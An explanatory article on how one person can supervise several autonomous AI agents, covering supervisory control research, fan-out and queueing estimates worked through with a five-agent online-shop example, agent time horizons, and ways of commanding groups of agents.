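# Human interfaces for supervising multiple autonomous AI agents

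## What it means to supervise several agents at once

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a human command for each one. One person can now start several agents, leave them to work for minutes or hours, and come back to questions, problems and finished work. The person has to tell each agent what to do, keep track of it, answer it when it gets stuck and judge what it produces. Most of the software people use for this job grew out of programs that answered one request at a time.

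*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A programmer writes a program's steps in advance, so a colleague can read and test them before anyone uses it. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so much of the checking has to happen while it works or afterwards.

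A session is one run of one agent on one task, with its own history of messages, actions and results. Someone who sets the same coding agent to work on three bugs has three sessions, and information from one doesn't reach the others unless a person or a program transfers it. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a goal into tasks, gives them to other agents and reports to the person. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a person can assign independent tasks and check on each session, or a lead agent can plan the work, assign it and supervise the other agents. Anthropic labels these lead-agent teams experimental and leaves them off by default.

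### From power plants and drones to office work

Engineers studied this kind of work, which they call supervisory control, decades before anyone built a language model. The supervisor sets goals, monitors automation and intervenes, but does not carry out the task by hand. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to the manager of a human staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. The paper considers aircraft, undersea vehicles, power stations and factory robots, and places one supervisor above many automated subsystems. In its strict sense of the term, the computer acts on new information by itself, with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. A coding agent that runs the tests, reads the error message and tries another fix easily meets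 that definition.

As drones and ground robots became able to steer themselves, military researchers in particular asked how many of them one operator could supervise, a number they call fan-out. Programmers faced the same question in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) describes the app for its coding agent Codex as a "command center for agents" and says the main challenge has moved from what agents can do to how people direct and supervise them. Anthropic followed in May 2026 with a single screen for all of a person's sessions. According to *Agent view in Claude Code*, people who ran agents in parallel had until then juggled terminal tabs and "an overloaded mental ledger" of what to tackle next. *Agent view* explains that the screen lists sessions that need input above those that are working or done, and that sessions keep running after the person closes it.

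Agents soon spread to office work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced the launch of an agent that can work on a project for hours across a person's apps and files. By then, more than 5 million people were using Codex every week, over 1 million of them for work outside software development. In *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge*, Gölles (2026) describes working alone with nine agents that prepare his meetings, draft quotes and write content, while only he talks to customers.

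Running several agents at once is much more common among OpenAI's employees than among other Codex users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counted overlapping Codex runs during one week in June 2026. About 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organizations never had two agents running at once. Only 11% of OpenAI's employees kept to one at a time, and nearly 29% had five or more running at once at some point in the week. OpenAI staff know the tools unusually well and face no usage limits, so their habits may hint at future use but don't represent current users in general. The study also counts two runs as parallel once they overlap for more than 30 seconds, a generous threshold that doesn't show whether anybody was supervising both.

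Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, also found that 69% of respondents use a single agent, 17% use several specialized ones and 16% use agents that overlap or coordinate. But 85% of those with specialized agents work with them daily, compared with 54% of those with a single agent. In mid-2026, then, only a minority of people, mainly heavy users, ran five agents.

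### One person, five agents

Suppose that a developer who looks after an online shop has started five agents this morning. An hour later, things stand like this:

| Agent | Task | State |
|---|---|---|
| Discount agent | Add discount codes to the checkout | Working, and editing the file that calculates an order's total |
| Tax agent | Fix a rounding error in the sales tax | Working, and editing the same file |
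| Records agent | Clean up old customer accounts | Waiting for an answer: delete accounts with no order in five years, or archive them? |
| Help agent | Rewrite the help pages | Finished, and waiting for review |
| Search agent | Find out why product search is slow | Working without trouble |

Sheridan and Hennessy divide a supervisor's behaviour into five repeating steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn. Planning means deciding what to hand to the machine and when it should stop. The developer's trouble began at this step. Discounts and tax both change the order total, so a more careful plan would have run those two tasks one after the other. Instructing means putting the plan into a form the computer can carry out, which once meant programming a controller and now mostly means writing a paragraph of English. Monitoring means watching normal operation and making small corrections,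 such as telling the search agent to leave image search alone.

Intervening means stopping a task, starting a different one or taking over by hand. The developer might halt the tax agent until the discount agent is done. Learning means using what happened to plan better next time, for instance by adding a standing instruction that only one agent at a time may edit the order-total file.

These steps run at different speeds. The supervisor moves between monitoring and small corrections within moments, takes longer to get from an intervention to a new instruction, and applies lessons to the next plan later still. A person with one agent can go through the cycle in order, but the developer has five agents, each at a different point in the cycle.

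The scheme dates from the time of controllers and power plants, and it fits some of the morning's work awkwardly. In 1984, intervention meant a person interrupting a machine, but the records agent has stopped by itself and the developer has to notice. The scheme has no separate step for reading the finished help pages, although that may take longer than everything else. Sheridan's list of six functions in *Automation* adds diagnosing problems, which the developer will need to do. If the tax agent's tests suddenly fail, the cause may be its own mistake or a change the discount agent has just made to the shared file.

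The broad division of labour has held up better. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions.

### Why a chat window serves this person badly

A chat window shows one conversation in chronological order. Foster points out that this kind of interaction assumes users know what the system is doing because they make a request and see the response. But an agent that works for an hour does most of its work while no one is watching.

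If the developer opened five chat windows, each would show the latest lines of its own session. None would show the collision over the order-total file, because each session's history contains only one side of it. The records agent's question would be at the bottom of a window that might be hidden behind another. A finished agent and a blocked agent would look much alike, because the text in both windows would have stopped moving.

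Even experienced users have trouble supervising several agents at once. Before building a dashboard for this work, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people in a Microsoft research organization who regularly run agents in parallel, most often three at a time. Participants periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question. One returned to the first window and could not remember what they had told the agent there to do. Another found that reconciling overlapping work in the same code took longer than doing the tasks one after the other would have. In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, an article from the Swedish research institute RISE, Sverker Janson mentions having seven agent terminals open. His colleague Laurynas Adomaitis acknowledges that this works but calls it a very poor interface that "visualizes nothing."

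Putting all five tasks into one long conversation would save the developer from searching through windows, but it makes the agent perform worse. *Switch-SWE* (2026) compared seven coding agents on matched sessions, in which the agent either worked on a task without interruption or returned to it after working on other unfinished tasks. Switching lowered the completion rate by 11.5 percentage points on average and raised the cost for all seven. In one coding tool, adding a module that picked out the relevant history and kept short summaries of each task recovered between 5.5 and 15.5 points. Better engineering may remove much of this penalty, but the developer would still have to read five tasks mixed together in one conversation.

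With an orchestrator, the person has one conversation, and the agents work in separate sessions beneath it. Groth (2026) describes in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* how he switched to this setup after months as the only link between his agents, copying bug reports from a support thread into a coding thread and trying to remember which agent was touching which code. He now has one orchestrator per project, which does none of the building. His account is one enthusiast's report and includes no comparison. An orchestrator also adds a layer between the person and the work.

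Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have two terms that describe the developer's problem, situation awareness and workload. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The developer has it if they see that two agents are editing one file, understand that the edits may clash, and expect that the shop could soon charge customers the wrong amount. Workload is the mental and physical demand that a task places on a person. It is easy to improve one by letting the other get worse. Reading every line from every agent would give the developer excellent awareness but an impossible workload, while ignoring four of the agents would lighten the workload but leave the developer unaware of what those four were doing.

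A person supervising several agents cannot read everything they write. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words of output for a single user request. An average adult reads about 238 words a minute, so reading the output from one request takes more than 13 minutes and from five takes over an hour, by which time the agents have written more. Sheridan and Hennessy advised in 1984 that a system should give the supervisor all the information that a particular decision needs "but no more", and should draw attention to whatever may require it.

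Human attention is already the scarce resource in supervising agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. The figure doesn't distinguish between people who were busy with another agent, had missed the question or were away, and an interface could help in only some of these cases.

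### How software agents differ from robots

Much of the research on supervising many machines used robots and drones, and it applies only partly to software agents. The most obvious difference is that software agents have no position on a map. A drone operator can see that two aircraft are converging, but no natural picture shows that the discount agent and the tax agent are converging on the same file. RISE's Adomaitis has explored strategy games as a model, with agents as units that a player can group, stop and start. Such a display needs an invented map, on which agents appear close together if they share files or if one's task depends on the other's result.

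A robot's work is also easier to see than a software agent's. A camera image shows when a delivery robot is stuck against a kerb, but somebody must read or test the text and code that software agents produce. An online checkout can appear to work normally even when a wrong tax calculation puts some totals a cent off. Foster adds that an agent's failure may result from a series of decisions that each looked reasonable, which leaves no single faulty step to find. People also tend to accept what an automated system gives them, which psychologists call automation bias.

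In other respects the developer has an easier job than a drone operator. A drone burns fuel while it waits for an answer, but the records agent can wait all afternoon with no harm except the delay. Much of what a coding agent does is also reversible. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, and OpenAI's Codex app can give each agent an isolated copy of the code, so the developer can discard a bad result. Separate copies would also stop the discount and tax agents from overwriting each other, but the developer would still face their disagreement when merging the two copies.

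An agent with the right permissions can take actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, spending money or deleting a database. Gölles's system sends nothing out without his approval, and he writes that this rule shaped its architecture more than anything else. The risk of irreversible actions also gives the developer a reason to look at the records agent before the help agent. The help pages can wait for a review, and the developer can revert a bad page, but a hasty "delete" might remove customer accounts that the shop can't restore.

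## Estimating how many agents one person can supervise

How many agents the developer can supervise depends mainly on two lengths of time. Activity time is how long an agent makes useful progress after an instruction. Interaction time is how long the developer spends on one agent each time it needs attention, including noticing, recalling, deciding and instructing. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed that the ratio of the two gives the number of robots a person can keep usefully active at once:

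fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Suppose each of the developer's agents works for 12 minutes after an instruction and then needs 3 minutes of attention. The developer can handle 20 requests an hour, and each leads to 12 minutes of agent work. That makes 240 minutes of work per hour, as much as four agents would do without a break. The equation gives the same answer, 12 / 3 = 4. To reach this output, the developer must never pause or miss a request, and must always have another useful task to hand out.

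### Activity time and neglect time

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, had earlier published a slightly different formula. It uses neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore an agent before it stops making useful progress:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

Activity time and neglect time differ when a robot keeps working while its operator attends to it. Olsen and Wood connect them through an overlap term, O, the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also active:

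activity time = O × interaction time + neglect time

Dividing both sides of the 2004 equation by interaction time gives fan-out = O + neglect time / interaction time. When O is 1, this is the 2003 formula. In Olsen and Wood's driving example, a car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so O is about 1, but the driver can hardly neglect it, so fan-out is also about 1. A factory robot stands still during setup, so O is zero, but it then runs for days or months after a day's work by its operator.

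The records agent behaves like the factory robot, because it asks its question and then does nothing until it gets an answer. With O at zero, 12 minutes of neglect time and 3 minutes of interaction time, the 2004 equation gives 4 and the 2003 formula gives 5. The results differ because the 2003 formula adds 1 to the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the ratio as the number of other robots a person can serve while one robot runs alone, and the added 1 as that robot. The developer could therefore have five agents open, with four working and one getting attention.

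Neglect time also depends on how much the person trusts the agent. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it without a user, by giving a simulated robot a random position and a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were much too high, because real users redirected robots before they got into trouble and often set short, safe goals, not trusting the robots to work out small problems. So Olsen and Wood instead measured activity time, from each command until the robot stopped making progress or the user gave it another command. Similarly, a developer who checks a coding agent every ten minutes reduces its neglect time to ten minutes, even if the agent could have run for an hour.

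### What takes up the interaction time

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into at least four parts:

- **Monitoring and selection:** looking over all the robots and deciding which one needs attention next.
- **Context switching:** recalling what that robot was doing and what had gone wrong.
- **Problem solving:** working out what it should do now.
- **Command expression:** using the mouse, keyboard or other device to tell it.

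When the records agent asks whether to delete or archive old accounts, the developer has to find the question, remember why the clean-up began, decide whether anyone might need the accounts again, and type "archive". Typing takes the least time of these steps. Olsen and Wood report that expressing the command is also a minor part of the interaction when one person controls several robots. A quicker way of entering commands therefore increases fan-out only slightly if people spend most of their time finding and understanding problems.

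Using an ordinary program mostly involves solving problems and expressing commands. Supervising several machines adds monitoring and context switching, both of which should take longer as the number of machines grows. How hard it is to resume a task also depends on when the interruption comes.

Greater autonomy can make commands slower to write. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and can then reason by itself for a long time. Its neglect time would be high, but writing the instructions might take so long that the operator would be worse off. A coding agent that needs a five-page specification before it can work for an hour has a similar drawback.

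The list has no separate part for judging finished work. The computer can record whether a maze robot has touched its target, but the developer can't tell whether the new pages are correct just because the help agent reports that it has finished. The 3 minutes in the example must therefore also cover some reading and testing.

### The maze races

To test their equation, Olsen and Wood built a game in which simulated robots searched random mazes for 10 targets. The player dragged a goal marker for each robot and tried to get a robot to every target as quickly as possible. Each part of the maze stayed dark until a robot had visited it. The player had 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to keep busy.

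All the robots had the same controls but handled obstacles differently. The simple robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bounce robot bounced off obstacles but never backed up, so dead ends trapped it. The plan robot could see everything within a fixed distance and worked out the shortest route through that area.

The first players were paid students who worked alone, and some of them did not try very hard, so Olsen and Wood switched to races with cash prizes. In the first series, eight people each ran eight races, two with simple robots, three with bounce robots and three with plan robots, for 64 runs in all. A second series was identical except that the mazes had fewer obstacles.

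Most of the interaction takes place in the player's head, so Olsen and Wood couldn't measure interaction time. Instead, they measured activity time and divided it by fan-out, which they measured by counting active robots at regular intervals. They call the result interaction effort because they don't claim it is an exact time.

| Obstacles | Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
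| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bounce | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Plan | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

If the equation holds, interaction effort should depend on the controls, not the robot. Interaction effort stayed near 3 in both series, with no statistically significant difference between robot types. Better robots and easier mazes raised fan-out by lengthening activity time. The number of robots a person could run therefore depended partly on the maze, since the same plan robots had a fan-out of 5.11 in one series and 9.09 in the other.

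The evidence for the equation is real but limited. Over a whole race, the average number of active robots equals the rate at which the player gives commands multiplied by the average time a robot stays active after each one. This relation, known in queueing theory as Little's law, holds even if the player is idle for half the race. Interaction effort is therefore the average time between commands, including idle time. In the races, this stayed about the same whether people had less or more capable robots. The races didn't measure how long players spent thinking about a robot.

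Interaction effort is still useful for comparing two interfaces. In a third series, Olsen and Wood cut the display from 1600×1200 to 800×600 pixels, so players had to scroll to see the whole maze. Interaction effort rose by 46% for simple robots, 25% for bounce robots and 26% for plan robots. Fan-out for the plan robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97, although the robots were as capable as before.

### Where the equation failed

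On the small display, interaction effort was no longer constant. It was 4.48 for simple robots and about 3.5 for the other two types, a statistically significant difference. Fan-out for the simple robots was 1.12, so a single robot kept players almost fully occupied. Olsen and Wood noticed that these players mostly entered commands and did very little planning, which made their task different from that of players with several robots.

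A fourth series varied the robots' speed. Faster robots reach obstacles sooner, which shortens activity time without changing the controls or the robots' intelligence. At the highest speed, players couldn't keep even one simple robot moving all the time, and fan-out was 0.89. With bounce robots, fan-out fell from 4.44 at the lowest speed to 1.62 at the highest, and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute the drop in interaction effort to people spending less time monitoring and switching between robots when fewer are active.

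The equation is hard to use for planning a team because interaction time, which is supposed to determine fan-out, also changes with it. If the developer needs 3 minutes per request with three agents open and 4 minutes with eight, the estimate falls from four active agents to three as the developer opens more.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean that more work gets done. The fastest bounce robots moved five times as fast as the slowest. Multiplying speed by the number of active robots shows that players with the fastest robots covered about 1.8 times as much ground as players with the slowest, although their fan-out was little more than a third as high. Olsen and Goodrich had warned that a designer could raise neglect time simply by slowing a robot down. Similarly, a faster coding agent lowers fan-out because it comes back with questions sooner, but a developer would still prefer it to a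 slower one.

A task may also have room for only a few robots. In Olsen and Wood's early tests, all the robots started in one corner and got in each other's way, so few were active no matter how skilled the player was. Similarly, a sixth agent doesn't help with the developer's shop if the only remaining task changes the same order-total file as another agent's task.

### The time agents spend waiting

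Both fan-out formulas describe a person who responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the delays that people cause. A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is helping another drone. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to a loss of situation awareness. A further wait occurs while the operator thinks about the problem and enters a solution, but they count that as part of interaction time. Their corrected formula is:

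fan-out = 1 + neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time)

Here, waiting time is the sum of the queueing delays and the delays from unnoticed problems.

In an experiment to measure these delays, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change their plans when something unexpected happened, which was 7 times in an easy half-hour session and 13 times in a hard one. Each participant had one of four scheduling aids: a text table, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, or a timeline with automatic arming and firing that the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

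Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easy sessions and 72% in the hard ones. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for an operator to notice them, 82 seconds during interactions, and 35 seconds in the queue.

Including the delays lowered the predicted number of drones in the hard sessions by 36% to 67% compared with the older formula, depending on the kind of help operators had. The prediction fell by 36% even for operators whose drones armed and fired automatically, because these operators still failed to notice problems.

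The computer's recommendations backfired because operators who received them focused so much on perfecting the future schedule that they neglected the present, and long queues built up late in the hard sessions. Only three people used each kind of help, so the percentages are rough. But the same problem could plausibly occur with any display that offers a supervisor suggestions, and the developer could have it too if an orchestrator kept proposing better ways to divide the work.

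### Three, five and eight agents: a worked example

The corrected formula requires a waiting time, but that time depends on the number of agents. Queueing theory provides a way to calculate it. Engineers have used the same approach for drones. For example, Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* covers one operator supervising a mixed team of air, surface and underwater vehicles.

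In the developer example, each agent works for an average of 12 minutes between requests, and each request takes an average of 3 minutes of the developer's attention. Both times vary randomly and follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common, long ones are rare, and an agent that has run for 20 minutes is no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just started. The developer notices every request at once and answers them in order of arrival. An agent does nothing while it waits. This is a finite-source queue, meaning only a fixed number of agents can make requests, and an agent that is already waiting can't make another.

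With three agents running, requests arrive at a rate of 3/12 per minute, and the developer completes them at a rate of 1/3 per minute. Over a long period, the number of agents needing attention must rise from zero to one as often as it falls from one to zero, so one agent needs attention 0.75 times as often as none does (3/12 divided by 1/3). By the same reasoning, the figure is 0.75 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.375 for two agents and 0.375 × 0.25 = 0.094 for all three. Adding these to 1 for the case in which no agent needs attention gives 2.219.

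The developer is therefore free for 1/2.219, or 45%, of the time and busy for the other 55%. At 3 minutes per request, the developer handles about 11 requests an hour, which keeps an average of 2.2 agents active. Each agent makes a request every 16.4 minutes on average, made up of 12 minutes of work, 1.4 minutes of waiting and 3 minutes of the developer's attention.

| Agents open | Average number active | Average wait per request | Developer busy |
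|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 minutes | 55% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.4 minutes | 69% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.7 minutes | 80% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 9.8 minutes | 97% |

The developer can keep at most four agents active, as the fan-out equation predicts, no matter how many are added. Going from five agents to eight adds only 0.7 of an active agent and more than doubles the wait. If requests came at regular intervals, the developer could keep four of five agents active with no waiting. Random timing reduces that to 3.2 because requests sometimes arrive together and sometimes don't arrive at all.

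The last column may matter more than the ceiling. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. By that standard, the developer should stop at four agents. The 70% figure is only a rough guide because the studies didn't involve people supervising coding agents, but someone busy 97% of the time clearly has no time left for a difficult problem.

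Shortening each interaction would help more than adding agents. If the developer needed 2 minutes per request instead of 3, an average of 3.8 out of five agents would be active, almost as many as with eight agents at 3 minutes, and the developer would be busy only 64% of the time. If requests still took 3 minutes but each went unnoticed for an average of 4 minutes, the average number active out of five would fall from 3.2 to 2.8.

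The example also shows a weakness in Cummings and Mitchell's formula. With the waiting times in the table, the formula predicts a capacity of 3.7 agents from the three-agent case, 2.8 from the five-agent case and 1.9 from the eight-agent case, so its prediction falls even as the number of active agents rises. It adds queueing time to interaction time, which counts an agent's wait as time the developer spends on that agent. During that wait, the developer is getting another agent back to work. Time lost to an unnoticed problem is different, because the developer may be doing nothing useful then.

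### How well the formulas predict

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared several estimates with people's actual performance. Twelve participants used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. After eight minutes, the maze "blew up" with any robots still inside. To pick up an object, participants had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a video image.

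Participants collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but they lost more robots in teams of six or eight than in teams of two or four. The best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. As the team grew, participants also became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

None of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings tried could reliably predict that range from measurements with a single team size:

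- Counting active robots, as Olsen and Wood did, gave a reasonable estimate of about four when participants had eight robots. With smaller teams it gave lower numbers, because nobody with two robots can keep four active.
- The 2003 formula also gave estimates that rose with the size of the team. People with few robots micromanaged them, which cut neglect time short, while people with many left them alone for longer.
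- Cummings and Mitchell's formula gave similar estimates for every team size, but all of them were too low.
- A method that also considered how well robots performed with and without attention gave an estimate of three from most team sizes and five from the six-robot team.

Interaction time hardly changed and was 2.34 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, contrary to Olsen and Wood's suggestion that each interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows. The participants may have adapted by managing each robot less closely. Whatever the reason, a person's performance with two agents is a poor predictor of their performance with eight.

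### Agents that depend on one another

Every estimate so far assumes that the agents are independent. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues define independence strictly, requiring that no robot can do another's job and that no robot's performance depends on another's. The discount and tax agents do not meet this definition, because each is changing a file that the other needs.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues also offer a test for teams of independent agents that aren't all alike. Each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose the help pages take 25 minutes to review and the tax agent can run alone for only 10. The developer's team fails the test even if the other three agents need no attention. The tax agent would be idle for part of the review unless the developer broke off to help it.

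When agents depend on one another, a single unanswered question can stop several of them. In the extreme case, every agent stops whenever any one of them needs help. With the same averages and five agents, all five run for an average of 2.4 minutes (12/5) before one makes a request, and then all five stop for 3 minutes. They work 44% of the time, which is equivalent to 2.2 active agents, compared with 3.2 if they were independent. With eight agents, the equivalent is 2.7 active agents, compared with 3.9. Most real projects probably lie between this case and full independence.

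Dependence also makes each request harder to answer. Before telling the tax agent how to round a discounted price, the developer has to find out what the discount agent did to it. That extra work can cancel out the benefit of a second agent, as one of Long and colleagues' interviewees found.

Supervision can take less work when several agents need the same decision. One rule about rounding could settle questions from both the discount agent and the tax agent. A single command can also direct a much larger group, which is how one person has controlled a swarm of about 100 robots. The fan-out equation doesn't cover this case because it assumes a separate interaction with each robot. Crandall and Cummings left teams with dependent tasks to future research, so their four-to-six result provides little evidence about five agents working on one program.

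### Whether longer runs raise fan-out

If interaction time stays the same, fan-out rises when agents work for longer. The best-known measure of how much AI agents can do alone is the time horizon from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, now reaches up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and doubles about every 3.6 months. Putting 27 hours into the fan-out equation with 3 minutes of attention would give 540 agents.

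That calculation is wrong because it treats a time horizon as an activity time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully. An agent might therefore take only an afternoon to finish a task that takes a human 27 hours, but it fails half the time on tasks of that length, so someone has to check whether it succeeded.

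The exact horizons are also less certain than their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

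In practice, agent runs have been far shorter than the horizons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares METR's estimate of nearly 5 hours for the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 with the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, according to an Anthropic figure quoted in the newsletter Latent Space, and had barely changed in months. If the person then spends another 45 seconds reading and replying, fan-out is 1.

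Anthropic concludes that the models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The maze players also set short goals because they didn't trust the robots with long ones. The Decoder reports that the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in September 2025 to over 45 in early 2026, rising steadily instead of jumping when Anthropic released a new model. This fits Anthropic's conclusion, because growing trust and more ambitious tasks could explain a steady rise better than the models' abilities alone.

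But people may also have good reasons to keep runs short. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how agents perform in research at Google and OpenAI, using OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) for the latter. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's research and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the strongest models in September 2026, Naam's figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's work. The ratios are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI ability, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to the method alone.

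Success also varies greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. A supervisor could leave an agent alone for much longer on some jobs than on others of the same length.

People seem to have intervened less often as agents improved. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If every intervention took the same time and session length didn't change, this would cut the attention each session needs by 39% and raise fan-out by about 64%. This calculation leaves out the time people spent checking results, which may have grown.

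Longer runs raise fan-out much less when review time grows with run length. Suppose that each interaction takes 1 minute for finding and instructing the agent, plus 1 minute of review for every 6 minutes the agent has worked. A 12-minute run then needs 3 minutes of attention, as before, and fan-out is 4. A two-hour run needs 21 minutes, and fan-out is 5.7, so making runs ten times as long adds fewer than two active agents. However long the runs, fan-out would never exceed 6, because reviewing the work of six agents would take all of the developer's time. If review took 2 minutes regardless of run length, fan-out for two-hour runs would be 40.

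Fan-out can even fall when mistakes are hard to find. If reviewing a two-hour run takes 45 minutes for this reason, the same developer can keep only 2.6 agents active.

Longer runs and longer reviews also make agents wait longer. If agents worked for two hours and then each needed half an hour of attention, fan-out would still be 4, and the developer with five agents would still have 3.2 of them active on average. But requests would wait an average of 37 minutes instead of 3.7, even those that needed only a one-word answer.

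Time horizons can't show which of these cases applies. In notes on the limitations of its measure, METR (2026) says that estimating research speedup from time horizons requires knowing how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them and checking their output. It suggests collecting this data from coding tool logs or screen recordings. Estimating fan-out for agents that run for hours requires the same data, with review time recorded separately for short and long runs.

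## Giving instructions to a group of agents

A person who instructs each agent separately has more to write each time an agent joins. They could instead give one order to several agents, call a play (a named, adjustable plan for a group), or describe the result they want and let the agents work out how to get it.

| Level of command | What the developer might write | What the agents decide |
|---|---|---|
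| One agent | "Tax agent: round once per order, not once per item." | How to make that change |
| A group | "Discount and tax agents: stop editing the order-total file." | What to do in the meantime |
| A play | "Run the bug-fix play on the sales-tax error." | The details of a familiar plan |
| A goal with constraints | "Get discount codes working by Friday without changing any tax rates." | The plan |
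| A goal for an orchestrator | The same goal, sent to one lead agent | The plan, who does what, and most answers to the agents' questions |

Commands further down the table take less writing per agent but leave more decisions to software.

### How the effort grows

Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, classify commands by how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. Drawing a search area on a map takes one action whether ten robots or a hundred search it, so the effort is constant, or O(1). Setting a route for each robot takes effort proportional to the number of robots, or O(n). Timing the routes of several aircraft so that they attack together takes effort that grows faster than the number of aircraft, which they write as O(>n).

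This faster growth happens because the robots depend on each other. Suppose two robots are pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to make the other robot push to straighten it, and then the first robot needs attention again. Sycara and Lewis expected such control to be extremely difficult even with a few robots, and focused their research on the other two kinds.

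A developer can tell every agent to stop at six o'clock with one message, but answering each agent's questions takes effort proportional to the number of agents. Coordinating agents that change each other's files can take much more, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Suppose each agent needs 3 minutes of instruction and each pair needs 1 minute of coordination. Five agents form 10 pairs and take 25 minutes, while eight form 28 pairs and take 52. Few projects require every pair to be coordinated, and the developer can remove some dependencies by giving agents separate files.

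A supervisor's effort stays constant as a swarm grows only if the robots coordinate themselves. Designers usually fix much of a swarm's behaviour in advance, which makes the swarm hard to redirect. In an experiment that Sycara and Lewis describe, 32 people helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. Participants either selected groups of robots and gave them orders or placed beacons that influenced nearby robots. An algorithm written for the task did better than the participants in open spaces, but participants who could select groups did better than the algorithm in complex spaces. Being able to command part of a group therefore helps a supervisor when the work gets complicated.

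Only the effort of giving the command stays constant as the number of agents grows. A developer can start eight coding agents with one sentence, but then has eight results to review.

### What a play contains

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* compares supervising unmanned vehicles to coaching a sports team. A coach can call a complicated move by name because the players already know it and can work out the details. Miller's Playbook software applied this idea to planning missions for unmanned combat aircraft.

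The play "Airfield Denial" already specifies that the aircraft must fly in, attack and fly out, and may also have to suppress air defences. A user who chooses it must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The user can then hand the plan to an automated planner or adjust it by choosing particular aircraft, limiting their altitude on takeoff, or deciding whether they fly in formation. Each task is divided into smaller tasks, so the user can specify one part in detail and leave the rest unspecified. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

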